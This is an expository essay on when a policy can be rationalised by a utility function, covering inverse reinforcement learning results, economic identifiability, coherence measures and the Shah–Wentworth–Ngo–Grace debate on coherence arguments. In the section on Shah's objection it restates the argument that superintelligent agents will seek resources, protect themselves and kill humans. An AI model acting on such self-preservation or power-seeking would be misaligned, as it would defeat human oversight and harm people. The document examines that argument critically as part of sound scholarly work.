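This has the same form as the earlier formula for deterministic policies, with −λ log π(a | s) as the penalty. Any non-negative penalties would work for a deterministic policy, but here the action probabilities determine them, so actions the agent rarely takes have large penalties.

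As an example, suppose an agent at either A or B moves with probability 0.9 and stays with probability 0.1. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| State and action | Probability | Utility if v is 0 everywhere | Utility if v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.1 | −2.303 | −2.203 |
| A, move | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.895 |
| B, stay | 0.1 | −2.303 | −2.303 |
| B, move | 0.9 | −0.105 | −1.005 |

Both columns of utilities lead to the same behaviour. The second column is the first plus the shaping terms from the start of this section, which are 0.1, 1, 0 and −0.9.

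The proof has two steps. Under the new objective, the optimal value of each state satisfies

$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{u(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')}{\lambda}\right).$$

If we put the utility from the theorem into this equation and set V = v, each term in the sum becomes π(a | s) times exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand side is v(s), as required. Cao and colleagues then show that no other V satisfies the equation. Discounting shrinks any difference between two solutions, so the largest and smallest differences must both be 0.

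With ten states and four actions, there are 40 utilities to find. The policy supplies 30 independent probabilities, three for each state, which leaves ten numbers free, the values of the ten states. Cao and colleagues show that one can usually remove this freedom by also observing a policy for the same reward under a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment. If one reward explains both policies, it is then unique up to a constant.

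The formula also has a version for a fixed number of steps, in which the policy, the utility and the values may all depend on time. The final values are the utilities of the final states, which one can choose in advance. So for any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any utility over final states, some choice of earlier rewards makes the policy optimal. This is an exact form of Wentworth's remark for agents that randomise, and it again relies on rewards that depend on the action.

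### When a randomising policy has a utility over states

Cao and colleagues also work out when the utility can ignore the action. Choose one action *a*₀ for comparison. A utility over states exists exactly when some *v* satisfies, for every state *s* and action *a*,

$$\lambda\left[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a_0 \mid s)\right] = \gamma \sum_{s'}\left[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a_0)\right]v(s').$$

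The left-hand side measures how strongly the agent favours *a* over *a*₀. The right-hand side is the difference between the expected values of the next states. If the utility doesn't depend on the action, this difference has to account for the agent's entire preference for *a* over *a*₀.

For the agent that moves with probability 0.9, the condition comparing moving with staying requires log 9 = 0.9 × [v(B) − v(A)] at A and log 9 = 0.9 × [v(A) − v(B)] at B. Adding the two gives 2 log 9 = 0, which is false, so no utility over states fits. This time even a constant utility fails, because it leaves only the entropy bonus to maximise, and the agent would then have to choose each action with equal probability.

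Suppose instead that the probability of moving is *p* at A and *q* at B. The two equations have a solution only if *q* = 1 − *p*, which means the agent is equally likely to be at B next whether it is at A or B now. Take *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.8, again with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Then the value and the utility of A must each exceed those of B by (log 4)/0.9 ≈ 1.54.

Most randomising policies therefore fail the condition. With ten states and four actions, it consists of 30 equations in ten unknowns, and adding a constant to every unknown doesn't affect whether the equations hold. If we draw the 30 probabilities at random from a continuous distribution, the chance that all the equations hold is 0. Deterministic policies fail far less often, because a deterministic choice only implies that the chosen action is at least as good as the others, while under the entropy objective the odds between two actions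 determine exactly how much better one is than the other.

Even when a policy satisfies the equations, the utility may not be unique. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. In a deterministic environment, the utility is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. On the walker's ring, all positions are linked if the number of positions is odd. If it is even, the odd-numbered and even-numbered positions form two separate groups.

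If no *v* satisfies the equations, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution. Putting it into Theorem 1 gives a utility that still depends on the action, but in a sense as little as possible.

### The same freedom in economics

Economists had already met this problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from decisions about education, work and retirement. In the standard model, a person chooses among several alternatives in each period. The utility of each alternative is the sum of a term that depends on circumstances the economist can observe and a random shock that only the person can observe. The person picks the best alternative, taking the future into account. The choices look random to the economist, who sees people in the same circumstances choose differently. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a common assumption, the choice probabilities have the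 same exponential form as under the entropy bonus.

The utility here depends on both the circumstances and the alternative, so it is a state-action utility. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, start from the general result, which they credit to Rust (1994), in *Structural estimation of markov decision processes*, that choices alone don't determine the utilities in such models. They show that in a two-period model, if we fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present utility and future value of one reference alternative, exactly one set of utilities for the other alternatives reproduces the observed choice probabilities. If we fix these differently, another set of utilities reproduces the same probabilities.

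The reference alternative has the same role as the free values in Theorem 1. For the agent that moves with probability 0.9 from both A and B, fixing the utility of staying at 0 in both states gives each state a value of 23.03 and moving a utility of log 9, or about 2.20. Fixing different utilities for staying would give different utilities for moving.

Magnac and Thesmar also recall Charles Manski's point that we can't infer the discount factor from choices. For any model in which people look ahead, some model in which they care only about the present predicts the same behaviour. For example, we can describe the agent that moves from A with probability 0.2 and from B with probability 0.8 in two ways. At γ = 0.9, it prefers being at A by 1.54 and attaches no utility to moving or staying themselves. At γ = 0, it dislikes the move out of A by log 4, or 1.39, and likes the move out of B by the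 same amount.

Despite this ambiguity, if we fix only the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, the data still determine how much better it is to choose a given alternative now and the reference alternative next period than to choose the reference alternative in both periods. To learn more, economists add restrictions on the utilities, such as a particular formula or the assumption that some circumstance doesn't affect them. Magnac and Thesmar show that such restrictions can identify the utilities, and that we can test the restrictions against the data when there are more of them than necessary. The assumption that utility depends only on the state is one such restriction, and the agent that moves with probability 0.9 from both states violates it.

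## Asking for more than a non-constant utility

Suppose there are two islands with two towns each and no boat between them. At each step, the agent can stay in its town or go to the other town on its island, and it always goes to the other town. On one island alone, this always-move policy maximises no non-constant utility over states, but on both islands together it does maximise one. An example is the utility that is 1 in both towns on the first island and 0 in both towns on the second. Whatever the agent does, it receives 1 at every step if it starts on the first island and 0 if it starts on the second, so always moving is optimal.

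This utility makes all 16 policies on the two islands optimal, so it can't explain why an agent follows one rather than another. The odd-even utility on a ring with an even number of positions has the same defect. Requiring the utility to be non-constant excludes only the most obvious of the utilities that make every policy optimal.

### Utilities that bear on choice

A utility *bears on choice* if one policy does worse by it than another from some state. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call a reward trivial if every policy earns the same expected total, so a utility bears on choice if it isn't trivial in roughly their sense.

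We can adapt the per-step test to this stricter requirement. If a utility doesn't bear on choice, all the actions in a state must be equally good. In a deterministic environment, any two states that the agent can enter from the same state must then have equal value. Cao and colleagues call such states linked, and linked states form groups, such as the two islands. All the states in a group have the same value under such a utility, so it can be non-constant only if there are at least two groups.

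Each arrow in the per-step graph joins two states that the agent can enter from the same place, so both states are in the same group, and we can choose the values in each group separately. Under the revised test, a policy therefore maximises a utility that affects choice exactly when at least one group is not strongly connected. On the two islands, the policy of always moving now fails because the arrows between each pair of towns form a cycle. The clockwise walker now fails on every ring, whether its length is odd or even.

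In many environments the stricter requirement changes nothing. If the agent can go from any state to any state in one step, there is only one group, and every non-constant utility can affect the agent's choices. A utility that gives 0 to a state the agent never enters and 1 to the rest can also affect its choices, as long as the agent could have entered that state. But this utility explains very little about an agent that avoids one state out of ten.

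### Being the only best policy

A stricter requirement is that some utility makes the policy uniquely optimal. Take *n* states again, each reachable from every other in one step. If a utility has a single best state, the only optimal policy goes there at once and stays. If two states tie for best, the agent can go to either, so no policy is uniquely optimal. Therefore only *n* policies can be uniquely optimal, one for each state.

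| States | Policies | Optimal for some non-constant utility | Uniquely optimal for some utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 21 | 3 |
| 4 | 256 | 232 | 4 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 9,996,371,200 | 10 |

For example, suppose an agent with ten states goes to state 1 from every other state, and from state 1 to state 2. It ends up alternating between the two. A utility of 1 in these two states and 0 elsewhere makes this policy optimal, but also 1,023 others, including those that settle in state 1 or state 2. The utility explains why the agent avoids the other eight states but not why it alternates.

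The per-step graph also shows whether a policy can be uniquely optimal. Suppose the environment is deterministic and no two actions in a state have the same effect. The policy is uniquely optimal only if value falls strictly along every arrow, which is possible exactly when the graph has no cycles. A policy that maximises only constant utilities has a graph whose cycles connect all the nodes, so many policies lie between these two cases.

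For the traveller who can be at home, on the train or at the seaside, every policy either passes both tests or fails both. The traveller has two options in each place, which gives eight policies. Each policy compares each pair of places exactly once, so its three arrows either form a circle or put the places in order. The two policies that form a circle fail both tests, and the other six are uniquely optimal. How many policies pass only the weaker test depends on how many options the agent has. With ten options in each of ten states, nearly every policy passes only the weaker test.

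Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that under any continuous distribution over reward functions, only a set of measure zero has more than one optimal trajectory from any state. Two actions with different effects tie only if the utilities satisfy a linear equation. A utility drawn from a continuous distribution satisfies any given such equation with probability 0, just as a random point in a square has probability 0 of lying on a given line. There are finitely many policies and states, and therefore finitely many such equations, so the probability of satisfying any of them is still 0.

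Therefore, if a policy isn't uniquely optimal for any utility, the utilities that rationalise it together have probability 0. In the ten-state environment, a utility drawn from a continuous distribution almost surely leads to one of ten policies. So Turner's remark gives us a reason to ignore utilities that depend on ties, if we think of the agent's utility as a random draw of this kind.

But an agent's utility may not be such a draw. Van Roy's chess player gives every won position a utility of 1 and has no reason to prefer one win to another. The player therefore has many optimal policies, and its choice of one winning line doesn't show that the utility is wrong. Turner's remark is also about the share of utilities with ties, not the share of policies that some utility makes uniquely optimal. The table and the traveller show that the share of such policies can range from one in a billion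 to three quarters.

### Singling out a set of policies

We can start with a set of policies instead of one, and ask for a utility that makes exactly those policies optimal. Abel and colleagues study this question for a designer who would accept any policy in the set and none outside it. Their rewards may depend on actions, so each individual policy is optimal for some reward, but for many sets there is still no reward that makes exactly the policies in the set optimal.

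In one of their examples, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can make just one of them optimal. In another, there are two states and two actions, and no reward can make optimal only the two policies that take different actions in the two states. Optimality is decided state by state, so if those two policies are optimal, the two that take the same action in both states are optimal too.

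Skalse and Abate generalise the second example. In their Proposition 1, a policy counts as optimal only if it is optimal from every state. A set of policies is then the full set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when we can give each state a non-empty list of permitted actions so that the set contains all the policies that keep to the lists and no others. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for the rest makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies for a reward share the same optimal values, so the actions that maximise value in each state form the lists.

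The four deterministic policies on A and B form 15 non-empty sets. By this rule, each state has three possible lists of actions, so rewards that may depend on actions can single out 3 × 3 = 9 of these sets. A utility over states can single out only three: "go to A" alone, "go to B" alone, and, if the utility is constant, all four policies together.

Abel and colleagues also estimated how often a random set of policies has a suitable reward. For each setting they drew 200 random sets, usually in an environment with four states and three actions, and checked each set with a linear program. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with one fell as the policies in a set became more different from each other, although they warn that trends like this may depend on the environments they chose.

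Skalse and Abate's rule suggests why differences matter so much. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies. Two policies can form a set of the required kind only if they differ in exactly one state. Each policy differs in exactly one state from eight of the other 80, so one pair in ten meets this condition. Three policies must agree in three states and use all three actions in the fourth, which is true of one triple in 790.

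Abel and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement: acceptable policies may earn different amounts of reward, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable policy. More sets of acceptable policies then have a suitable reward. For instance, if the only unacceptable policy takes the second action in both states, a designer can give that action a lower reward in each state. But the set of policies that take opposite actions in the two states can still fail. If the actions don't affect where the agent goes, the two acceptable policies together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

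A stronger requirement is that the utility rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate prefer this requirement because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. At γ = 0.9, the traveller's two earlier utilities for home, train and seaside, (3, 0, 4) and (0, 0, 1), both make the travel policy optimal. But starting from home, the first gives 30 for staying there for ever and 15.8 for shuttling between home and the train, while the second gives 0 for both.

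### Counting the utilities that fit

A policy that is optimal for a wide range of utilities seems to have a better claim to being goal-directed than one that needs a carefully chosen utility. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* builds a measure on this idea. It compares two ways of producing a policy at random. One way is to draw a reward function and then draw one of the policies that are optimal for it. The other is to draw a policy directly, with every policy equally likely. The *coherence* of a policy π is the ratio

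$$C(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{draw a reward, then an optimal policy})}{P(\pi \mid \text{draw a policy})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the policy is equally likely under both methods. The simplest version draws the reward for every transition independently and uniformly between −1 and 1.

We can work out this ratio exactly for the four policies between A and B. For "always move" to be optimal at γ = 0.9, the reward for staying at A must be at most

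$$\frac{r(A,\text{move}) + 0.9\,r(B,\text{move})}{1.9},$$

and the same must hold at B with A and B exchanged. Uniform rewards satisfy both conditions with probability 0.292. A direct draw picks the policy with probability 0.25, so the ratio is 1.17. The table gives this ratio and those for the other policies, along with the ratios under two other ways of drawing rewards.

| Policy | Uniform rewards on transitions | Uniform utilities over states | Lazzati and Metelli's distribution |
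|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1.36 | 2 | 1 |
| Go to B | 1.36 | 2 | 1 |
| Always move | 1.17 | 0 | 1 |
| Always stay | 0.12 | 0 | 1 |

With rewards on transitions, "always move" scores as slightly more coherent than an average policy, although no non-constant utility over states rationalises it. "Always stay" scores very low, because staying in both places is optimal only if the two rewards for staying are nearly equal. If we draw utilities over states instead, both policies score 0. Xu, Ngo and Soto allow either kind of reward, but whether their measure agrees with the test for utilities over states depends on which kind we use.

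The last column comes from Lazzati and Metelli, who want to infer rewards without favouring any policy in advance. They show that drawing rewards uniformly can favour some policies, which they regard as a bias. They bound the state values and penalties that make up each state-action utility, and adjust the bounds for each policy so that every deterministic policy is optimal for the same volume of utilities. If we draw rewards uniformly from the resulting set, every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal, and every coherence ratio is 1.

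The ratio therefore depends on the policy, on which utilities we consider likely, and on γ. At γ = 0, only an action's immediate reward counts. If rewards are independent and uniform, each action in a state is then equally likely to be best, and every policy has a ratio of 1. With such rewards, the ratio can differ from 1 only because an optimal agent looks ahead.

#### Simple rewards and the classifier

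Xu, Ngo and Soto also want to give more weight to simple reward functions, by which they mean those that are 0 on most transitions. They draw a number *k* between 1 and the number of transitions, give random rewards to *k* transitions and leave the others at 0. On average, about half the transitions get a random reward.

By this notion of simplicity, the reward for "always move" is as simple as the one for "go to A". A single reward of 1 for moving from A, with 0 for everything else, makes "always move" uniquely optimal, since the agent has to return to A to earn the reward again. "Go to A" also needs a single reward, for staying at A.

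Xu, Ngo and Soto remark that if *k* is always 1, many policies will have a coherence of 0 because they aren't optimal for any reward that sparse. This is right if rewards are positive, but their rewards can also be negative. A single penalty on an action that a policy doesn't take makes that policy optimal, just as a utility of 0 at a state it never enters does. With ten states, four actions and ties broken uniformly among the optimal policies, the half of draws that contain a penalty are enough to give every policy a ratio of at least 0.5. Turner's remark doesn't apply to sparse rewards, which leave many ties, because a distribution that often gives exactly 0 isn't continuous.

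Computing the ratio directly is hard in larger environments, because so few reward functions make any particular policy optimal. Xu, Ngo and Soto therefore estimate it with a classifier. They produce half the policies by each method and train the classifier to tell which method a policy came from. If *q* is the probability it gives to "this policy is optimal for a random reward", Bayes' theorem gives

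$$C(\pi) = \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

They generated 10,000 deterministic environments with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. In every state, at least one action left the agent where it was. They drew sparse rewards, solved half the environments for an optimal policy and chose random policies for the other half. The classifiers, a small neural network and a logistic regression, had no access to the rewards.

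The most useful single feature was the number of states in which the policy stays put, followed by the number of options available in the states it visits, and then the time it takes to enter a loop. Policies were less likely to be optimal for a random reward if they stayed put in more states, and more likely if they visited states with more options. "Always stay" is an example of the first effect. Combining the features improved accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did not do noticeably better than the logistic regression.

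These results show that optimal policies in such environments have recognisable features, but it's less clear that the classifier measures how goal-directed a single policy is. Sparse rewards often leave several policies tied, so the classifier may partly have learned how the solver breaks ties. The classifiers also failed to separate policies drawn with sparse rewards from those drawn with rewards everywhere, so we learn little about simplicity from the experiment.

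The habits also depend on the structure of the environment. When Xu, Ngo and Soto drew the transition probabilities at random, the optimal policies for different rewards were spread roughly evenly, and no policy came up more than three times. This is weak evidence on its own, because with about a million policies, few would repeat anyway. But it fits the theorem by Harwood, Faustino and Altair that each policy is optimal in an equal share of random environments.

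*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses similar sampling methods but calls the property goal-directedness instead of coherence. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if we can describe it well as having one. On this view, a measure should compare the goal-based description with an alternative, which in this paper is that the policy was chosen at random.

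*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) bases its measure on the maximum entropy principle, which also underlies the entropy bonus of Cao and colleagues. It notes that any such measure must avoid the result that every policy maximises some utility fitted to its own behaviour. It does this by restricting utilities to a chosen set of variables that excludes the agent's actions, such as the states of a Markov decision process.

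To see how this restriction affects "always move", consider agents that maximise a utility over the states A and B plus an entropy bonus. As we saw, if they move with probability *p* at A, they move with probability 1 − *p* at B. If we give the two states equal weight, the agent that best predicts "always move" has *p* = ½, so its utility is constant and its prediction is no better than a coin toss. The restriction has this effect only if the states don't record the agent's previous position.

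### Predicting what happens when the actions change

A utility can also do more than fit the behaviour we have already seen. If it describes what the agent wants, it should predict what the agent will do when its actions have different effects.

Suppose an agent presses "stay" at A and "move" at B. It goes to A and remains there, so a utility that prefers A rationalises the policy. Now someone swaps the effects of the two buttons in both places. If the agent still wants to be at A, it will press "move" at A and "stay" at B. If it presses the same buttons as before, it will go to B and remain there.

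An agent with the second habit maximises a non-constant utility in each environment, but not the same one in both, because the first environment requires u(A) ≥ u(B) and the second requires u(B) ≥ u(A). No non-constant utility over states can make a fixed set of button presses optimal under every wiring. If *y* has a higher utility than *x*, we can wire the buttons so that the agent's usual button at *x* keeps it there and another button takes it to *y*, where it can stay for ever.

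To test a policy in several environments at once, we can put the inequalities from all of them into the same linear programs, but the result can then depend on the discount factor. In a single environment we can adjust the utility to suit a new discount factor. The adjustment depends on the transitions, so it may not work in two environments together. Abel and colleagues prove that several environments may have no suitable reward in common even if each has one separately, and even when rewards can depend on actions.

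The utility that assigns 1 to each of the policy's actions and 0 to all others always predicts that the agent will press the same buttons. Lazzati and Metelli derive this utility by averaging all the rewards that could explain a deterministic policy, using the distribution that treats every policy equally. After rescaling, the average is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the others in every state the demonstrator visits. They tested it in a ten-by-ten grid after reversing the directions of the arrow buttons, and the resulting policy tended to repeat the demonstrator's button presses. Averaging over all the rewards that fit the behaviour therefore leads to imitation of the actions, regardless of which places the demonstrator was trying to reach.

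#### When a utility over states carries over

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for conditions under which a reward inferred in one environment gives the right behaviour in all others. Their Theorem 5.1 assumes that

- the agent's true utility depends only on the state;
- the agent maximises this utility plus an entropy bonus;
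- all states are linked, in the sense used by Cao and colleagues;
- the inferred utility also depends only on the state and leads to the same policy as the true one.

The theorem concludes that the inferred utility equals the true one plus a constant, so both lead to the same behaviour under any transitions.

For the proof, let *r* be the true utility and *r′* the inferred one. With an entropy bonus, two rewards lead to the same policy only if they differ by a shaping term, so for some function *f*

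$$r'(s) - r(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s') - f(s)$$

for every state *s* and action *a*. The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the average of *f* over the next states must be the same for every action. In a deterministic environment, *f* must then be equal at any two states that the agent can enter from the same place. Since all states are linked, *f* is constant, and so is the difference between the two utilities.

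Fu and colleagues also state the theorem for random transitions, but their proof has a gap there. Only the average of *f* has to be the same for every action, so *f* can still differ between possible next states. Suppose both buttons at A and both buttons at B send the agent to either place with equal probability. Fu and colleagues' definition counts A and B as linked. But the agent's choices don't affect where it goes, so every utility over states leads to the same behaviour and we can't infer the true one. For random transitions, the theorem needs the stronger condition that only a constant *f* has the same average after every action.

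The theorem also depends on the entropy bonus. Without it, the agent's choices show which actions are better but not by how much, and the theorem fails even for the traveller, whose three states are all linked. At γ = 0.9, the travel policy is optimal for a utility of 3, 0 and 4 for home, train and seaside, and also for a utility of 0, 1 and 2, so travellers with either utility behave the same way. But if the line to the sea closes, so that riding on leaves the traveller on the train, a traveller at home with the first utility stays there, while one with the second boards the train and stays on it.

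Their Theorem 5.2 is the converse, that an inferred reward must depend only on the state if it leads to the right policy under all transitions. To show why, they use an agent that repeatedly chooses between a good place and a bad place and returns to the start after each visit. An observer can explain this behaviour by a reward for the button that leads to the good place. If someone then swaps the buttons, an agent with this reward goes to the bad place every time.

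This theorem also assumes that the true utility depends only on the state, but some agents may like to change places. A utility that equals 1 whenever the agent's next position differs from its present one explains "always move". It also correctly predicts that the agent will press "stay" wherever the buttons have been swapped, because it describes what the agent wants. This utility depends on transitions, so good predictions in new environments are evidence for a utility but don't show that it must be over states.

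Fu and colleagues tested their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in random environments with 16 states and four actions. The true reward was 1 for any action taken in one state. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, it matched the true reward and led to the best behaviour under new transitions. When it could also depend on the action, it explained the original behaviour, but under new transitions the agent did only slightly better than one acting at random.

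They then trained a reward in a small maze where a moving point had to pass a wall on the left, and changed the maze so that it had to pass on the right. Of the inference methods they tried, only theirs with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl forward in a new way and scored 130, compared with 316 for a robot trained on the true reward. Another inference method scored −43 even with a state-only reward, so restricting the reward to states isn't enough by itself.

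The restriction can also make it harder to reproduce the original behaviour. On a standard running task called Half-Cheetah, with no change to the robot or its surroundings, their method scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not.

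## What each sense supports in arguments about agents' preferences

People use "every policy has a utility function" in at least five senses. The claim is true in only two of them, and different arguments rely on different senses.

| Sense: the policy is… | True of every policy? | Argument that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| optimal for some utility, possibly constant | Yes | None, since it excludes nothing |
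| optimal for a non-constant utility over actions or histories | Yes | Shah's objection that maximising a utility is an empty constraint |
| optimal for a non-constant utility over states | No | Wentworth's reply that coherence limits behaviour |
| uniquely optimal for a utility over states | No | Predictions of an agent's actions from its utility |
| optimal for a simple utility, or for the same one in several environments | No | Warnings about goal-directed AI |

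The rows are not strictly ordered from weak to strong. "Always move" fails in the third row, yet a single utility over transitions explains it however the buttons are wired. An agent that always presses the same buttons can pass the fourth row in each environment separately, even though no single non-constant utility over states fits all the environments. So an argument that establishes one row and then relies on another needs a further premise. Much of the dispute about coherence arguments is about what that premise is.

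### Shah's objection and Wentworth's reply

A *coherence argument* is an argument that an agent which avoids self-defeating choices must act as if it maximised expected utility. The theorem people cite most often is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. These preferences match the expected values of some utility function exactly when they meet four conditions:

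- *completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- *transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z;
- *independence*: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, preserves a preference between them;
- *continuity*: no lottery is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it settles every comparison.

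Rohin Shah published his objection in December 2018. In a later comment on Katja Grace's post for AI Impacts, he set out the argument he was attacking: we will have superintelligent agents; they will follow the principles of rationality, so they will satisfy the four conditions; we can therefore model them as maximising expected utility; and therefore they will seek resources, protect themselves and kill us all.

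Shah objects to the last step. We can model any agent as maximising expected utility if the utility function may reward whatever the agent does after each history, so we can't infer from this that the agent is dangerous. His examples are a robot that just twitches, an agent that always takes the option labelled "A" and an agent that acts at random. Each maximises some utility function, and there is no particular way to exploit them, but none would gather resources.

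He makes a similar point about the worry that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, except that it mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. Maximising this slightly wrong function leads at worst to a stubbed toe. The worry makes sense for errors in some high-level goal, so it already assumes that the agent has such a goal.

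Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot. He also expects an agent with an explicitly written utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. Both are claims about what people build and how they build it, and neither follows from the theorem.

Wentworth replies that coherence is about utility over particular things, typically far away in time from the decisions that affect them, and was never about utility "over anything at all". He compares it to the theory of electric fields. We can produce any field by placing charges freely, so we can't rule out any field if we don't know where the charges are. In a vacuum, however, only some fields are possible. Similarly, a utility that may reward every action can explain any behaviour, but a utility over final states can't.

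The counterexample supports Wentworth here. If every policy maximised a non-constant utility over states, the constraint would rule out nothing for states too, but it rules out "always stay" and "always move". These policies also answer another common criticism, that nobody will offer a superintelligent agent a series of bad trades. Wentworth notes that his theorem involves no trades or adversaries. An agent that likes A and always moves gets 5.26 instead of a possible 10, even with nobody else in the environment.

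But the constraint is weak. In the environment where the agent can go from any of ten states to any other, all but about four policies in ten thousand satisfy it. We therefore learn almost nothing about what an agent there will do from the fact that it maximises a non-constant utility over states. Knowing that its policy was uniquely optimal would narrow the possibilities to ten policies, but that claim needs its own argument.

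The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to any set of outcomes, and Shah points out that these can be states or whole histories. Choosing states is the stronger assumption, and the counterexample doesn't show that an agent's utility has to take that form. When a commenter suggested that an AI would surely have a utility over states of the world, Shah replied that his main point was that the argument relies on such an intuition. He also doubted that a utility over states would be enough for the argument, unless the states were very coarse and recorded only the features that people care about.

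Shah and Wentworth can both be right. Coherence rules out some behaviour if an agent's utility is over states, but it doesn't imply that the utility is over states. Wentworth notes that Shah knew his own criticism was misleading on its own and was using it to make a different point.

### States, trajectories and what an observer can see

Richard Ngo asks what it would mean for an agent's observed behaviour to be coherent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, including preferences between lotteries it will never face. But an observer sees only one course of events, in which the agent's information is imperfect and its preferences may change. Ngo considers two definitions of coherence for observed behaviour. In the first, the agent has preferences over states, which don't depend on what happened earlier. In the second, it has preferences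 over *trajectories*, whole sequences of states and actions.

The first definition rules out some ordinary goals. Ngo imagines a writer who wants a book to find at least one reader in each of the next thousand years. A utility over states that gives 1 to each year in which the book has a reader doesn't capture this goal. Suppose one plan guarantees readers in 999 of those years, and another has an even chance of readers in all of them or in none. Without discounting, the first plan has an expected utility of 999 and the second has 500. The writer would still choose the second, because the first is certain to fail.

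In a model, we could fix this by adding to the state a record of whether the chain of readers has ever broken. Ngo argues that the real world may contain no such record. Perhaps nobody remembers whether anyone read the book 300 years ago, and the documents may be false. He credits Shah with a similar example of someone who wants to play a great song all the way through, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

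The second definition allows these goals, but it also allows everything else. Whatever an agent does over a finite number of steps, some preference over trajectories ranks it above all the alternatives. Ngo regards this as a decisive objection to using the second definition for claims about how agents will appear.

A finite record of behaviour can still refute a utility over states. Suppose we see an agent go from A to B and back, and we know that it could have stayed each time. The argument against "always move" needs only those two steps, so they rule out every non-constant per-step utility over states. In the environment with ten states where the agent can go anywhere, ten steps that take it into all ten states are enough, because an optimal agent only enters states of the highest value. In both cases we need to know what else the agent could have done, but we don't need to see the rest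 of its policy.

Ngo also objects that, under the first definition, any behaviour is coherent, because an agent that is indifferent between all states may do anything. He suggests ruling out preferences with too much indifference, but dislikes this because someone has to decide how much is too much. Requiring a non-constant utility avoids that decision, since a utility either is constant or isn't, but it still permits nearly total indifference. For example, an agent with ten states could care only about avoiding one of them.

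The other objection is that if the agent doesn't know exactly how the world works, we can only ask it to do what is best given its beliefs, and Ngo argues that any finite record of behaviour is optimal under some strange set of prior beliefs. An agent that likes A and always moves might be convinced that, from the next step on, the "move" button will leave it at A. Each time this turns out to be false, it can still believe that the change is one step away. We could insist on reasonable priors, but nobody agrees on exactly which priors are reasonable.

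Wei Dai, commenting on Ngo's post, proposed a way to choose the outcomes. Two trajectories belong to the same class if no optimisation process in our world is likely to favour one over the other, and utility depends only on the class. If a robot twitches at random, nobody cares which pattern it twitches in, so the patterns belong to the same class and no utility over classes can single out the one that occurred.

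In the environment of A and B, we can use this proposal to judge "always move" only after we have said what people care about. If somebody cares whether the agent keeps moving, trajectories with different amounts of movement fall into different classes, and a utility over classes can reward moving. If people care only about where the agent ends up, the policy fails the final-state test as before. Ngo answered that the argument then rests on facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence doesn't add much to those facts. He seems right about where the premise comes from, but once we have it, we can still use the coherence test to find which policies it excludes.

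### A pressure towards coherence

In a 2021 post for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argued that people take Shah's objection to show more than it does. Coherence can matter by making some behaviour more probable, even if it makes none impossible. An agent may also be incoherent even if an observer can find a utility that fits its behaviour, because coherence also depends on the agent's internal preferences and beliefs.

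Her main example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 a week for a membership whose classes its owner can't attend, when it could have had the ordinary membership for $5. Some utility over histories fits these choices, since the program might prefer exactly this sequence of deals. But if it only wants good memberships and to save money, and weighs the two differently in each deal, then it is wasting something it cares about and has a reason to change.

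Grace describes three ways such a reason could take effect. The agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. She expects the corrected agent to resemble the original. For example, a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably end up valuing it at about twelve. It is much less likely to end up wanting an elaborate sequence of purchases for its own sake. The corrected creature also wastes less effort and so pursues its goals more effectively, which is why Grace thinks coherence tends to make agents more goal-directed.

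She doesn't claim to know how strong this tendency is. Human beings are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, so it can't be overwhelming. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* says that the pressure applies only to things whose choices might frustrate their own preferences, and that it may often be too weak to matter.

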